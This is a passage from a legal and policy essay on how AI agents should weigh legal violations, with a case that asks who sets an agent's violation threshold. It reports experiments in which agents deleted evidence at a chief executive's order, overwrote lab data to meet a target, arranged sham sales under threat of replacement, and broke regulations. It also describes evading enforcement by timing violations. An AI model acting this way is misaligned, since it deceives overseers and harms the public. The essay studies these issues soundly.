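The firm makes $2 on each parking stop, or $20,000 a day on 10,000 stops. The city could end this by fining more than 3 percent of stops or by raising the fine above $300. If it does neither, Easterbrook and Fischel would infer that the city is willing to tolerate the stops. That inference isn't absurd, given that New York City created a programme that reduces parking fines for delivery companies if they give up the right to contest them.

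By the same formula, the firm should alter the hours records, because $300 is more than $50. But the firm would gain its $300 by imposing $1,300 of expected harm on other people. A fine gives the firm the right incentive only if it equals the harm divided by the chance of getting caught. That comes to $100 for parking, which is the actual fine, and $260,000 for the altered record.

The agent can also affect the chance of a fine. Forging a record is a way to avoid detection, so the better the agent forges, the more profitable forgery looks. An agent that maximised profit by this formula could learn when traffic wardens work and park illegally more often when they are off duty.

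Easterbrook and Fischel could reply that falsifying safety records is much worse than breaching an economic regulation, and most people would agree. But then someone at the firm has to sort the laws into those it must obey and those it may treat as prices. The formula doesn't help with that sorting, which is most of what the firm has to decide when it sets a violation threshold.

### Why Delaware rejects the calculation

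Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, doesn't let directors reason this way. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders accused Massey's leaders of putting profit before safety law and tried to block the company's sale. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), Vice Chancellor Leo Strine let the sale go ahead, but wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". He held that directors and managers can't be loyal to a company by knowingly causing it to seek profit by breaking the law, and he made no exception for violations that earn more than they cost.

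Directors also have to look for violations. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they must show that the directors made no real attempt or consciously ignored warnings. In a 2023 McDonald's case, the same court held that officers have a similar duty within their area of responsibility.

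These rulings matter more for an AI agent than for human drivers. A manager may suspect that drivers park illegally, but a compliance officer who sets a written limit of 20 illegal stops a day and logs each one creates proof that the firm knew. A cautious lawyer would advise her to set the limit at zero, or to give no number and tell the agent to "use reasonable judgement" about parking. The second option leaves the firm with a threshold that nobody, including its own board, can easily check.

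Delaware's rule also protects the company and its shareholders rather than the public. A cyclist who swerves around the van can't sue under the rule, and few shareholders would sue over illegal parking that makes the company money.

### Why a compliance officer might do it well

A compliance officer can ask colleagues about facts that the developer never sees. If she learns that a customer's entrance is next to a school, she can forbid illegal stops there the same day.

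A compliance officer may also be penalized personally for failing to act. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial crime agency imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, for failing to act against outlets that the agency said were involved in fraud. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. Such cases are rare, and they give an officer much more reason to worry about fraud than about parking violations.

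A company can also earn leniency by having a good compliance program. The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* helps prosecutors decide how a program should affect the form of a settlement or prosecution, according to Global Relay's *The DOJ revises Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs to spotlight new tech*. Prosecutors ask whether the program is well designed, whether it has enough resources and power, and whether it works in practice. Federal sentencing guidelines take three points off a company's culpability score for an effective program, which lowers the range of possible fines by 60 percent for a company that starts at the standard five points.

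The department added AI to the guidance in September 2024. Nicole Argentieri, then head of its Criminal Division, said that prosecutors would examine how companies manage the risks of AI "both in their business and in their compliance programs" (Law360, *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*). Their questions include what controls keep the technology within the law and how the company compares it with human decision-making. *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) was still basing its advice to companies on this update in March 2026. The guidance gives the delivery firm a good reason to keep logs and test its agent. But prosecutors apply it only when they are already investigating a company for a crime, so it has little influence on how the firm treats parking stops or late reports.

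### Can someone on the payroll be independent?

Rewarding companies for their compliance programs risks rewarding programs that don't work, a danger the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied in employment law. American civil rights statutes banned discrimination without saying in detail what employers had to do. Companies responded with written policies and grievance procedures, and their lawyers and personnel managers spread these as good practice. Judges then began to treat these procedures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what it means.

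Edelman and her colleagues (2011) analyzed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to companies' own procedures. Judges deferred most when plaintiffs had little power and the court could not directly observe how the company behaved. Both conditions will often hold when an outsider complains about a company's AI agent. In *EAIR*, a judge who saw only the company's written rules would find a sensible $40 cap, although the company's agents broke it in 80 percent of runs.

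Boeing is a harder test of independence because some of its employees had a formal duty to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA authorises them to certify parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated how the aircraft had been certified. Much of its 2020 report concerned MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the agency.

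The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, in which 39 percent of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each representative and by banning supervisors from interfering with their work. The delivery firm's compliance officer has much weaker protection. The firm appoints her, decides her bonus and can usually dismiss her, and she has no duty to give a regulator her honest opinion about parking.

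### What agents do under business pressure

Even an independent compliance officer shares the agent with colleagues who want it to save money. Several recent experiments placed agents in this position.

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor the messages of a fictional bank and told them to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then wrote that he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive ordered the agent to delete the employee's messages. The agents complied in 105 of 160 runs. Seven models complied every time and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the messages in all ten of its runs and the newer GPT-5.2 in none, so the developer's training determined whether the same order worked. The plot is so lurid that some models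 may have recognised it as a test.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had agents run on twelve models buy printer toner for a company whose legal department had added an environmental regulation to the system prompt. The cheapest supplier with the right certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. When the board told the agent to put cost first, five models bought from certified suppliers in at most 4 percent of runs. A deadline had a stronger effect, as no model complied more than 9 percent of the time when an employee claimed to be in a hurry and the prompt described the regulation neutrally and its enforcement as weak. The neutral wording was not phrased as a command, so some of these agents may have taken the rule as optional.

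The same researchers also found that some models acted on the profitable-violation argument without being asked to. Given a clear command and no mention of a fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34 percent of the time. That fine equals the price difference, so the company couldn't lose money by breaking the rule and would usually gain. Five of the twelve models still complied every time. For models like Gemini, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the fine out of the prompt.

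A performance target alone was often enough to make AI models break rules in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which gave them 40 office tasks whose targets were hard to reach honestly. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. The MiniMax M2.7 model treated the other 25 laboratory results on file as apparent data entry errors and overwrote them with passing values. An agent could give the same excuse for correcting the delivery firm's log. Each task came in two versions, one ordering the agent to reach the target and one merely stating it. In 50 cases a model broke the rules only when ordered to reach the target, in 30 only when the target was merely stated, and in 109 both times. Other AI models scored the results, without human verification.

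In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) let agents run competing coffee companies. They saw no misconduct until they gave two rival roasters a revenue target and threatened to replace any agent that missed it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then proposed that the rivals sell each other coffee at wildly inflated prices, so that both could report the revenue. When another copy of Astra ran the rival, this happened in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same target, refused each time. The simulation had no rule against such trades, but a real auditor would suspect fraud. The inflated trades between the two copies of Astra stopped when the researchers added one sentence that either prohibited sham sales as fraud or warned of an external audit.

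Agents also break the law because nobody has told them to check. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked agents running on eleven models to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the pictures were protected by copyright and half were free to use, so an agent choosing at random would infringe about half the time. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, the models did only slightly better. In about 45 percent of the violations the researchers examined, the agent had never opened the file's copyright notice. A reminder to respect copyright cut the violation rate to between 10 and 25 percent, compared with 0 to 7 percent for people given the same reminder.

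| Experiment | Pressure on the agent | Models | Violations, from best to worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivasseau | Order from the chief executive | 16 | 0% to 100% |
| Okamoto and colleagues | Cheaper illegal option, various fines and wordings | 12 | 10.5% to 56.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Performance target | 12 | 0% to 62.8% |
| Sugiura and colleagues | Revenue target and threat of replacement | Astra with four different rivals | 0 of 3 runs to 3 of 3 |
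| Hui and colleagues | None beyond the task | 11 | 38% to 50% |

The researchers designed each task to tempt the agent to break the law, so these figures don't measure how often working agents do so. They are better evidence of how much the result depends on the model and on a few words in the prompt.

### If the firm controls the threshold

The agent would receive the compliance officer's risk limit alongside targets from the sales director and deadlines from the dispatcher. Okamoto and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to follow all laws whatever the user asked. Under deadline pressure, this instruction restored full compliance in one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, but three others still never complied. They conclude that companies should send rushed requests to a human reviewer. The compliance officer would therefore also need a say over targets and deadlines, which the sales director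 would probably resist.

Choosing the model is also part of setting the threshold. Hui and colleagues found that when a user told the agents not to worry about licences, all four models with public weights infringed more often than after a neutral request, while all seven proprietary models infringed less often. A compliance officer can test models before the firm buys one. She could use the method of *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), from the AI Safety Initiative Groningen, which gives agents harmless requests that could lead to illegal acts, then compares their actions with a list based on the relevant legislation. She would have to repeat such tests after every update. On the tasks of Li and colleagues, violations rose from 6.3 percent with GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent with GPT-5.5. A firm that wanted a tolerant agent could use the same tests to choose a model that commits more violations.

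Such a firm could get violations without ordering them by setting an ambitious target, leaving out the sentence about fraud and not reading the logs. Okamoto and colleagues found that in 96 percent of violations the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so a manager who read that reasoning would usually learn what had happened. Under *Massey*, a manager who learns of profitable violations and lets them continue is in a worse legal position than one who never looked. *Caremark* discourages deliberate ignorance, but only where shareholders can prove bad faith.

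The firm's software contract gives it no authority to relax traffic law, and other road users can't see its risk limit or make anyone at the firm answer their objections. These problems matter little when the compliance officer makes the agent stricter. If the transport agency tolerates reports up to five days late, she can tell the agent to file no more than three days late without anyone's permission. But if she allows seven days, she is deciding how far a public rule binds her own employer.

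## Can courts settle it after the fact?

Courts avoid the compliance officer's conflict of interest, because a judge gains nothing when the delivery firm files its reports seven days late. They could also set an agent's violation threshold without anyone writing it in advance. The agent acts, someone sues or prosecutes, a judge decides whether the act was legal, and developers and deployers then adjust their agents.

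A judgment usually settles only one part of a threshold, the probability that an act is illegal. If a court holds that unloading isn't parking, the chance that a two-minute stop to unload breaks the ordinance drops from 60 percent to almost nothing. But the court won't decide whether an agent should refuse at a 20 percent or a 5 percent chance of a breach, because judges decide disputes about past acts. Developers would also have to infer how serious a breach is from the size of fines and damages.

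Courts sometimes rule on how small a breach must be for the law to ignore it. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the US Supreme Court let employers disregard a few seconds or minutes of unpaid work beyond scheduled hours. In 2018 the California Supreme Court refused to extend that tolerance to Douglas Troester, a Starbucks shift supervisor who regularly spent four to ten minutes closing the shop after clocking out. Over 17 months, his unpaid time came to 12 hours and 50 minutes, worth $102.67. An employer that looked at each evening separately would never have paid him for that time. The delivery firm's agent must likewise choose whether to count 10,000 short stops separately or together.

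### Rules and standards

In a 1992 article in the *Duke Law Journal*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared rules, which get their content before people act, with standards, which get most of their content afterwards, when a court applies them to what somebody did. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write because officials have to study the subject in advance. Standards take more work each time a person has to figure out what the law requires or a court has to apply it. Kaplow concluded that rules are better for frequent conduct and standards are better for rare and varied conduct.

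Suppose the transport agency can either set a five-day limit for late reports or require firms to file "within a reasonable time". The five-day figure is invented.

| | Five-day rule | "Reasonable time" standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Legal advice per late report | $1 | $50 |
| Court costs, averaged over all late reports | $5 | $25 |

The rule costs $480,000 more to write but saves $69 on every late report, so it pays for itself after about 7,000 of them. A country's hauliers could easily file that many in a year. Whether a van may cross a closed bridge to deliver insulin might come up 50 times a year, so at the same costs, a rule on it would take about 140 years to pay for itself. A court can decide that question when it arises.

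AI agents change these costs. If an agent could advise on the standard for $1 too, the rule would break even at 24,000 late reports instead of 7,000. Kaplow noted that a precedent can turn a standard into something close to a rule, because later courts follow it. But the law stays unclear until the first judgment, and agents act very often. If the first judgment on parking took three years, the delivery firm alone would make about nine million stops in the meantime.

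### Predicting what a court would hold

An agent could predict a court's judgment instead of waiting for it. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing than letting the agent rely on its own reading of the law, which might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions. Prediction ties the agent to the people whom the legal system already trusts to settle doubtful questions. It also produces a probability that can be compared with a threshold, though someone else still has to choose the threshold.

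The agent must ignore some ways of winning a case. O'Keefe and colleagues would have it disregard the possibility of bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the president to pardon it. Otherwise, altering the hours records would look more lawful the more thoroughly the agent destroyed the originals. Similarly, when federal judges have to guess how a state's highest court would interpret state law, they can't base the guess on a justice being easy to bribe.

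Few two-minute stops reach court, so the agent has to ask how a judge would rule if one did. That question has no good answer where no court could hear the case. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court in a form that judges can decide. An agent working under those rules has few judgments to learn from.

Participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI raised a different problem: a prediction doesn't include the reasons behind it. O'Keefe and colleagues report that people need an agent's reasons to contest its decisions or work out who is liable. If the agent tells the dispatcher only that 82 percent of judges would find a stop illegal, he can't discover that it has misread the sign for a loading bay. Judges' opinions are also imperfect training material for predictions, because judges often deliberately leave out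 parts of their reasoning.

The agent also has to decide which court's ruling to predict. That choice mattered in the first case about AI agents to reach a US federal appeals court.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. It accused Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep Comet away from Amazon's users, and said that AI agents don't have eyes to see Amazon's advertising. Perplexity had in effect decided for itself that a shopper's permission was enough for the Assistant to use Amazon, even though Amazon objected.

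Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. To win under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case continues. Stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*

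Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 11 June. Law360 reported that one of them worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old law to AI. On 4 August the panel overturned the injunction because it thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

The decision depended on how the Assistant works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon's computers and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also applied the rule of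 lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused, because Amazon's interpretation might have made ordinary users criminals.

The judges kept the decision narrow. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong like negligence). They added in a footnote that Amazon could still set terms of service for its own users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but warns that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet". In comments on that post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the shoppers. He also notes that a software company that does more for its users might at some undefined point become the one that legally acts.

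On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026) and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the panel's ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint to allege that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

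Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the activities of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

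An agent that followed the latest ruling would have stopped shopping on Amazon in March and started again in August. A better agent would predict how the highest court likely to consider the question would rule, and in March it would still have been unsure. If courts applied the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to other laws, the delivery firm would be responsible for what its agent does, because the firm is the tool's user. The developer would then have less reason to change the agent's threshold.

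### Harms too small for a lawsuit

The Amazon case also shows what courts do well. Both companies could answer each other's arguments before judges with no stake in online shopping, and outsiders could submit arguments too. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that a broad reading of the hacking laws would threaten tools that journalists and researchers use. Groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla explained how the browser communicates with Amazon, and the judges found their account consistent with what both companies had said. The judges published their reasons, so other people can point out mistakes.

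Courts can also force companies to hand over evidence. A family suing the delivery firm could demand the agent's logs, and might obtain the developer's instructions to its graders, which outsiders otherwise never see.

But lawsuits are slow and expensive. After almost 13 months, Amazon and Perplexity were still arguing about which claims could go forward. Both can afford years of lawyers' fees, unlike a haulier with three vans or most people its drivers might injure. The companies could also settle at any time. A settlement can end a dispute without a court ruling on what the law requires, and the parties can keep its terms secret, so other developers may learn nothing from it.

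Many violations never reach court. A website that loses $4,000 a year to unauthorised agents can't bring the same federal claim as Amazon, because the statute requires a loss of at least $5,000. A cyclist who swerves around the delivery firm's van and isn't hurt has nothing to claim. The city can fine the firm $100, but neither side will pay a lawyer to argue whether unloading counts as parking.

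American courts allow class actions, in which a few people sue for everyone with the same complaint. Two users of Comet filed one against Perplexity on 27 November 2026. They allege that the browser sent the company the address of every page they visited, even after they had tried to prevent this by switching off a setting. They are asking for $5,000 per violation under California law, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026). The court has not yet approved a class or ruled on the claims. In a similar case against Google, a jury awarded $425.7 million in September 2025 for data that Google had allegedly collected over eight years, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. Google has appealed. Class actions can make many small harms worth a lawyer's time, but the people affected first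 have to notice them, and they can't see an agent accept a false log entry the way a driver can see a van in a bus lane.

### Liability and insurance

Even people who never sue can benefit if the threat of lawsuits makes firms careful. Participants at the workshop disagreed about how well this would work for AI agents. Some were optimistic about adapting the rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do at work, or the related law on companies. A firm that had to pay for its agent's wrongs would have a reason to choose a stricter threshold.

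The sceptics pointed out that developers and deployers already insure themselves against claims by outsiders, so liability makes them safer only if insurers price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. Suppose a lax rule on log corrections saves the delivery firm $50,000 a year and causes $200,000 of expected crash damage. Without insurance, the firm would tighten the rule. If its insurer can't see the agent's settings and charges every haulier the same premium, the firm can keep the lax rule and save the $50,000. The sceptics consider the market for cyber insurance similar, and insurers there seem to have done little to improve security. Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, but it is too early to know whether they will gather better data.

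The sceptics have the better argument for now, at least for office work. An insurer can count crashes, but has little data on how often agents accept false corrections. It could demand logs and test the agent before setting a premium, but then the insurer would also have a say over the threshold.

Liability also depends on what a court considers reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues describe research in which jurors judging negligence cared more about how common a precaution was than about its cost and effectiveness. If most hauliers use the same model and it accepts log corrections without checking them, jurors may consider that normal. The developer would then have influenced the standard by which a court judges its customers. One proposal would instead treat an AI system as unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same work. Common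 practice would then be no defence, but once agents do nearly all the work, the average will mostly reflect their own record.

Criminal cases have a further difficulty, because falsifying a record is usually a crime only if someone knew the entry was false. If the agent altered the hours without telling anyone and the law treats it as a tool, a prosecutor may find that nobody at the firm knew. Courts have not yet settled whether to attribute mental states to AI systems. Most workshop participants favoured attributing whatever mental state best explains a system's behaviour, though many doubted that it has mental states at all.

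### Does the law need people to break it?

Judges can only decide the cases brought to them, and many cases start when somebody breaks a law or comes close to it. Bart Custers objects to perfect enforcement because violations expose outdated rules and give courts and legislatures a reason to reconsider them. In the Netherlands, the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a doctor who had ended a patient's life at her request could plead a conflict of duties. In 2001, Parliament passed a law permitting euthanasia under strict conditions. The Supreme Court would not have had the 1984 case to decide if software had prevented the doctor from acting.

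Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that when AI agents enforce a law, people who want to challenge it might face penalties before they can take their case to court.

Custers's argument supports less tolerance than it first seems to. The Dutch doctor made a decision and defended it in court. When an agent secretly makes forty illegal stops, nobody has to defend them, and no judge learns that the parking rule is outdated. A person can also still break a law themselves after an agent refuses to help, although this will become harder as agents take over more work. American courts can sometimes issue a declaratory judgment, which settles the parties' rights before either breaks the law. The delivery firm could ask for one about unloading if it had a genuine dispute with the city.

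So there is some reason to let an agent help with a deliberate test case if the client chooses the violation, expects to defend it openly and puts nobody at serious risk. A general allowance for petty breaches needs a different justification, such as the leeway legislators expected when they wrote the rule.

### One judge, every agent

A human workforce responds slowly to a new judgment. Lawyers read it, disagree about its scope and advise their clients at different times. In the United States, a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges in the same district. AI agents could react much faster and all in the same way. Kolt expects agents to rely on a small number of underlying models, which would make their behaviour highly correlated. If those models search for new judgments every night and follow the latest one, a ruling about one haulier could change how every haulier's agent behaves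 the next day.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change the interpretation of law for all law-following agents. Even an honest judge would spread her mistakes and personal legal philosophy across the country, and interested parties would put more pressure on the judiciary. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If agents everywhere adopted every judge's interpretation, they would restore much of the nationwide effect of those broader injunctions.

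Under one proposal, disputes about the law governing AI agents would go first to panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases, because the public needs to accept the results. Random selection would stop companies from filing in a district where they expect a friendly judge.

A panel would also reduce the influence of unusual views. If 20 percent of judges hold an eccentric view of when a late report is illegal, one randomly chosen judge in five will rule that way, but a majority of a random panel of three will do so only about 10 percent of the time. With five judges, the chance falls to about 6 percent. However, a panel makes an error more likely when most judges share it. If 60 percent of judges misunderstand how an agent works, a panel of three will get the answer wrong about 65 percent of the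 time.

The proposal is worth trying for the few questions that would affect nearly all agents, but it would use three times as many judges. Someone would also have to decide which cases qualify, and a case that matters for agents may formally be about something else, as *Amazon v. Perplexity* was about a 1980s hacking law. State courts would still interpret most traffic rules. Developers could reduce the danger without extra judges by having agents give a single trial ruling limited weight until an appeals court has ruled, but developers would then be deciding how much weight each court gets.

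### The family in court

Suppose a family sues the delivery firm and the developer after a crash with an exhausted driver whose false log correction the agent accepted.

The judge's authority comes from a constitution and statutes, and a legislature that dislikes her reading of a statute can amend it. She can decide the dispute between these parties but has no mandate to write a general policy on log corrections. Judges do make policy choices, though, as when the Ninth Circuit panel wrote that restraining Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

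The public can read the reasons if the case ends in a judgment, but if the firm's insurer pays the family to settle, other hauliers may never learn that the agent was at fault.

Courts give injured outsiders a better way to contest a threshold than any developer, regulator or compliance officer does. The family can sue without a contract with anyone, and the defendants have to answer. This comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense. But people can sue only after they have suffered a harm that is large enough and traceable to the agent, so the families whom other tired drivers narrowly missed have no case.

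The judge is also more independent than the other candidates, because she neither sells the agent nor profits from its work, and no agency's budget depends on her answer. She knows how to interpret the rules on driving hours, but she has to learn from the parties' experts how the agent came to accept the correction. By the time she rules, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. Her judgment will prevent the next crash only if the developer can find out why the old model accepted the correction so readily and keep the new one from doing the same.

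## Who decides when the agent works for the government?

A family can take the delivery firm to court because the firm doesn't control the court or the law. Now suppose the transport agency buys its own AI agent to look for exhausted drivers. An official tells it to collect a month of phone location records on every commercial driver in the country, without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get even a week of such records from a phone company. The agency's lawyers argue that trucking is a closely regulated industry, where inspectors often need no warrant. The agent estimates an 85 percent chance that a court would disagree with them.

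The transport agency is now the deployer, so it is one of the institutions the agent should restrain. But it also interprets the rules on driving hours, enforces them and can choose to overlook breaches. If the search is a crime, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and its own lawyers may have approved the search.

### Why lawsuits restrain officials less

O'Keefe and colleagues expect lawsuits and prosecutions to be a much weaker check on government agents than on private ones, partly because officials have immunity. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Most other officials have qualified immunity, so they pay damages only if they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Qualified immunity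 protects them most when the technology is new, because no court will yet have ruled on, for example, a similar search by an AI agent.

Officials who lose in court rarely pay the damages themselves. The law professor Joanna Schwartz studied about 80 American police forces and found that governments paid 99.98 percent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases. The president can also pardon federal crimes, even before anyone files charges.

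Courts dismiss some disputes without deciding whether the government acted legally. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the challengers could not show that the government had intercepted their own conversations or certainly would. A driver whose records the agent had collected in secret would have the same difficulty proving it.

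AI agents also have no fear of prison, which restrains some human officials. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine agents at the tax authority that pick political opponents for audits and leave no record of a conscious decision, so the victims have no evidence to show a judge. They therefore want the law to require law-following agents wherever the government uses its most coercive domestic powers, including surveillance, prosecution and prisons. They would be less strict about an agent that writes leaflets for national parks.

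### How the executive branch interprets the law for itself

If the transport agency's lawyers disagree with other government lawyers about the phone records, the executive branch can settle the question itself. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole branch. Presidents usually leave this to the attorney general, who leaves most of it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small group of lawyers in the Justice Department. Agencies treat the OLC's opinions as binding. Many are secret, and outsiders can't appeal them.

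An OLC opinion can protect people who relied on it even if it is wrong. In August 2002 the OLC advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in 2003, withdrew that opinion in 2004. But in 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said the Justice Department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith and within the OLC's advice, so the opinion worked like a safe harbor even though no legislature had enacted it.

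President Trump tightened this system in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. Under the order, the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general bind all executive branch employees in their official work. No employee may advance a contrary interpretation "as the position of the United States" without authorisation from the president or written authorisation from the attorney general. The rule covers regulations, guidance and arguments in court. If a lawyer at the transport agency thought the search was illegal, she could presumably still tell her colleagues, but she couldn't publish that as the agency's view once the attorney general had decided it was legal.

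The order applies to employees and doesn't mention AI agents. An agency could get the same result from an agent by putting the attorney general's opinion in the system prompt and telling the agent to treat it as the law.

### Would a refusal intrude on the president's authority?

*Law-Following AI* leaves open, as its eighth research question, whether Congress could make the executive branch use agents that sometimes refuse to follow the president's interpretation of the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that such a law would be constitutional, but they want an airtight case because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power.

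The Constitution gives the executive power to the president and makes him responsible for executing the laws faithfully. To execute a law, he has to decide what it means, and often he can't wait for a court. If a human official disagrees with him, he can persuade her or, in many posts, replace her. If agents did most of the government's work and ran on a few models, they could stop a policy everywhere at once if they disagreed with him. The agents might also be wrong, and voters can't remove them.

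The power to interpret statutes, however, does not include the power to override them. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration ordered captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little obeyed, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court held him personally liable for the damage. If a president's mistaken reading of a statute could not protect a naval officer who followed it, it is hard to see why Congress must let the government buy software that would do the same. Congress also controls government funding, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that it fund government AI agents only if the government first proves, by a method Congress specifies, that they follow the law.

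The agent's refusal also leaves the president other options, such as giving the task to a human official, who can decide whether to carry it out under her own name.

The case for refusal is good when the law is clear and much weaker when it is doubtful. An agent that rejected every presidential interpretation it thought was probably wrong would be deciding questions that the Constitution leaves to officials and judges. Congress could instead tell agents to accept a written OLC opinion on an unsettled question, but to refuse if a court has rejected that interpretation or if the act is on a short list of grave violations. Under that rule, the transport agency's agent might have to collect the phone records despite its estimate of 85 percent. Congress would then have good reason to insist on seeing the opinion, because a court can't reject an argument that nobody outside the government knows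 about.

All of this concerns agents that Congress requires to refuse. A developer that decides on its own to train its model to refuse government orders raises a different problem, because the developer isn't a branch of government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 that problem led to two lawsuits between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the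 department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

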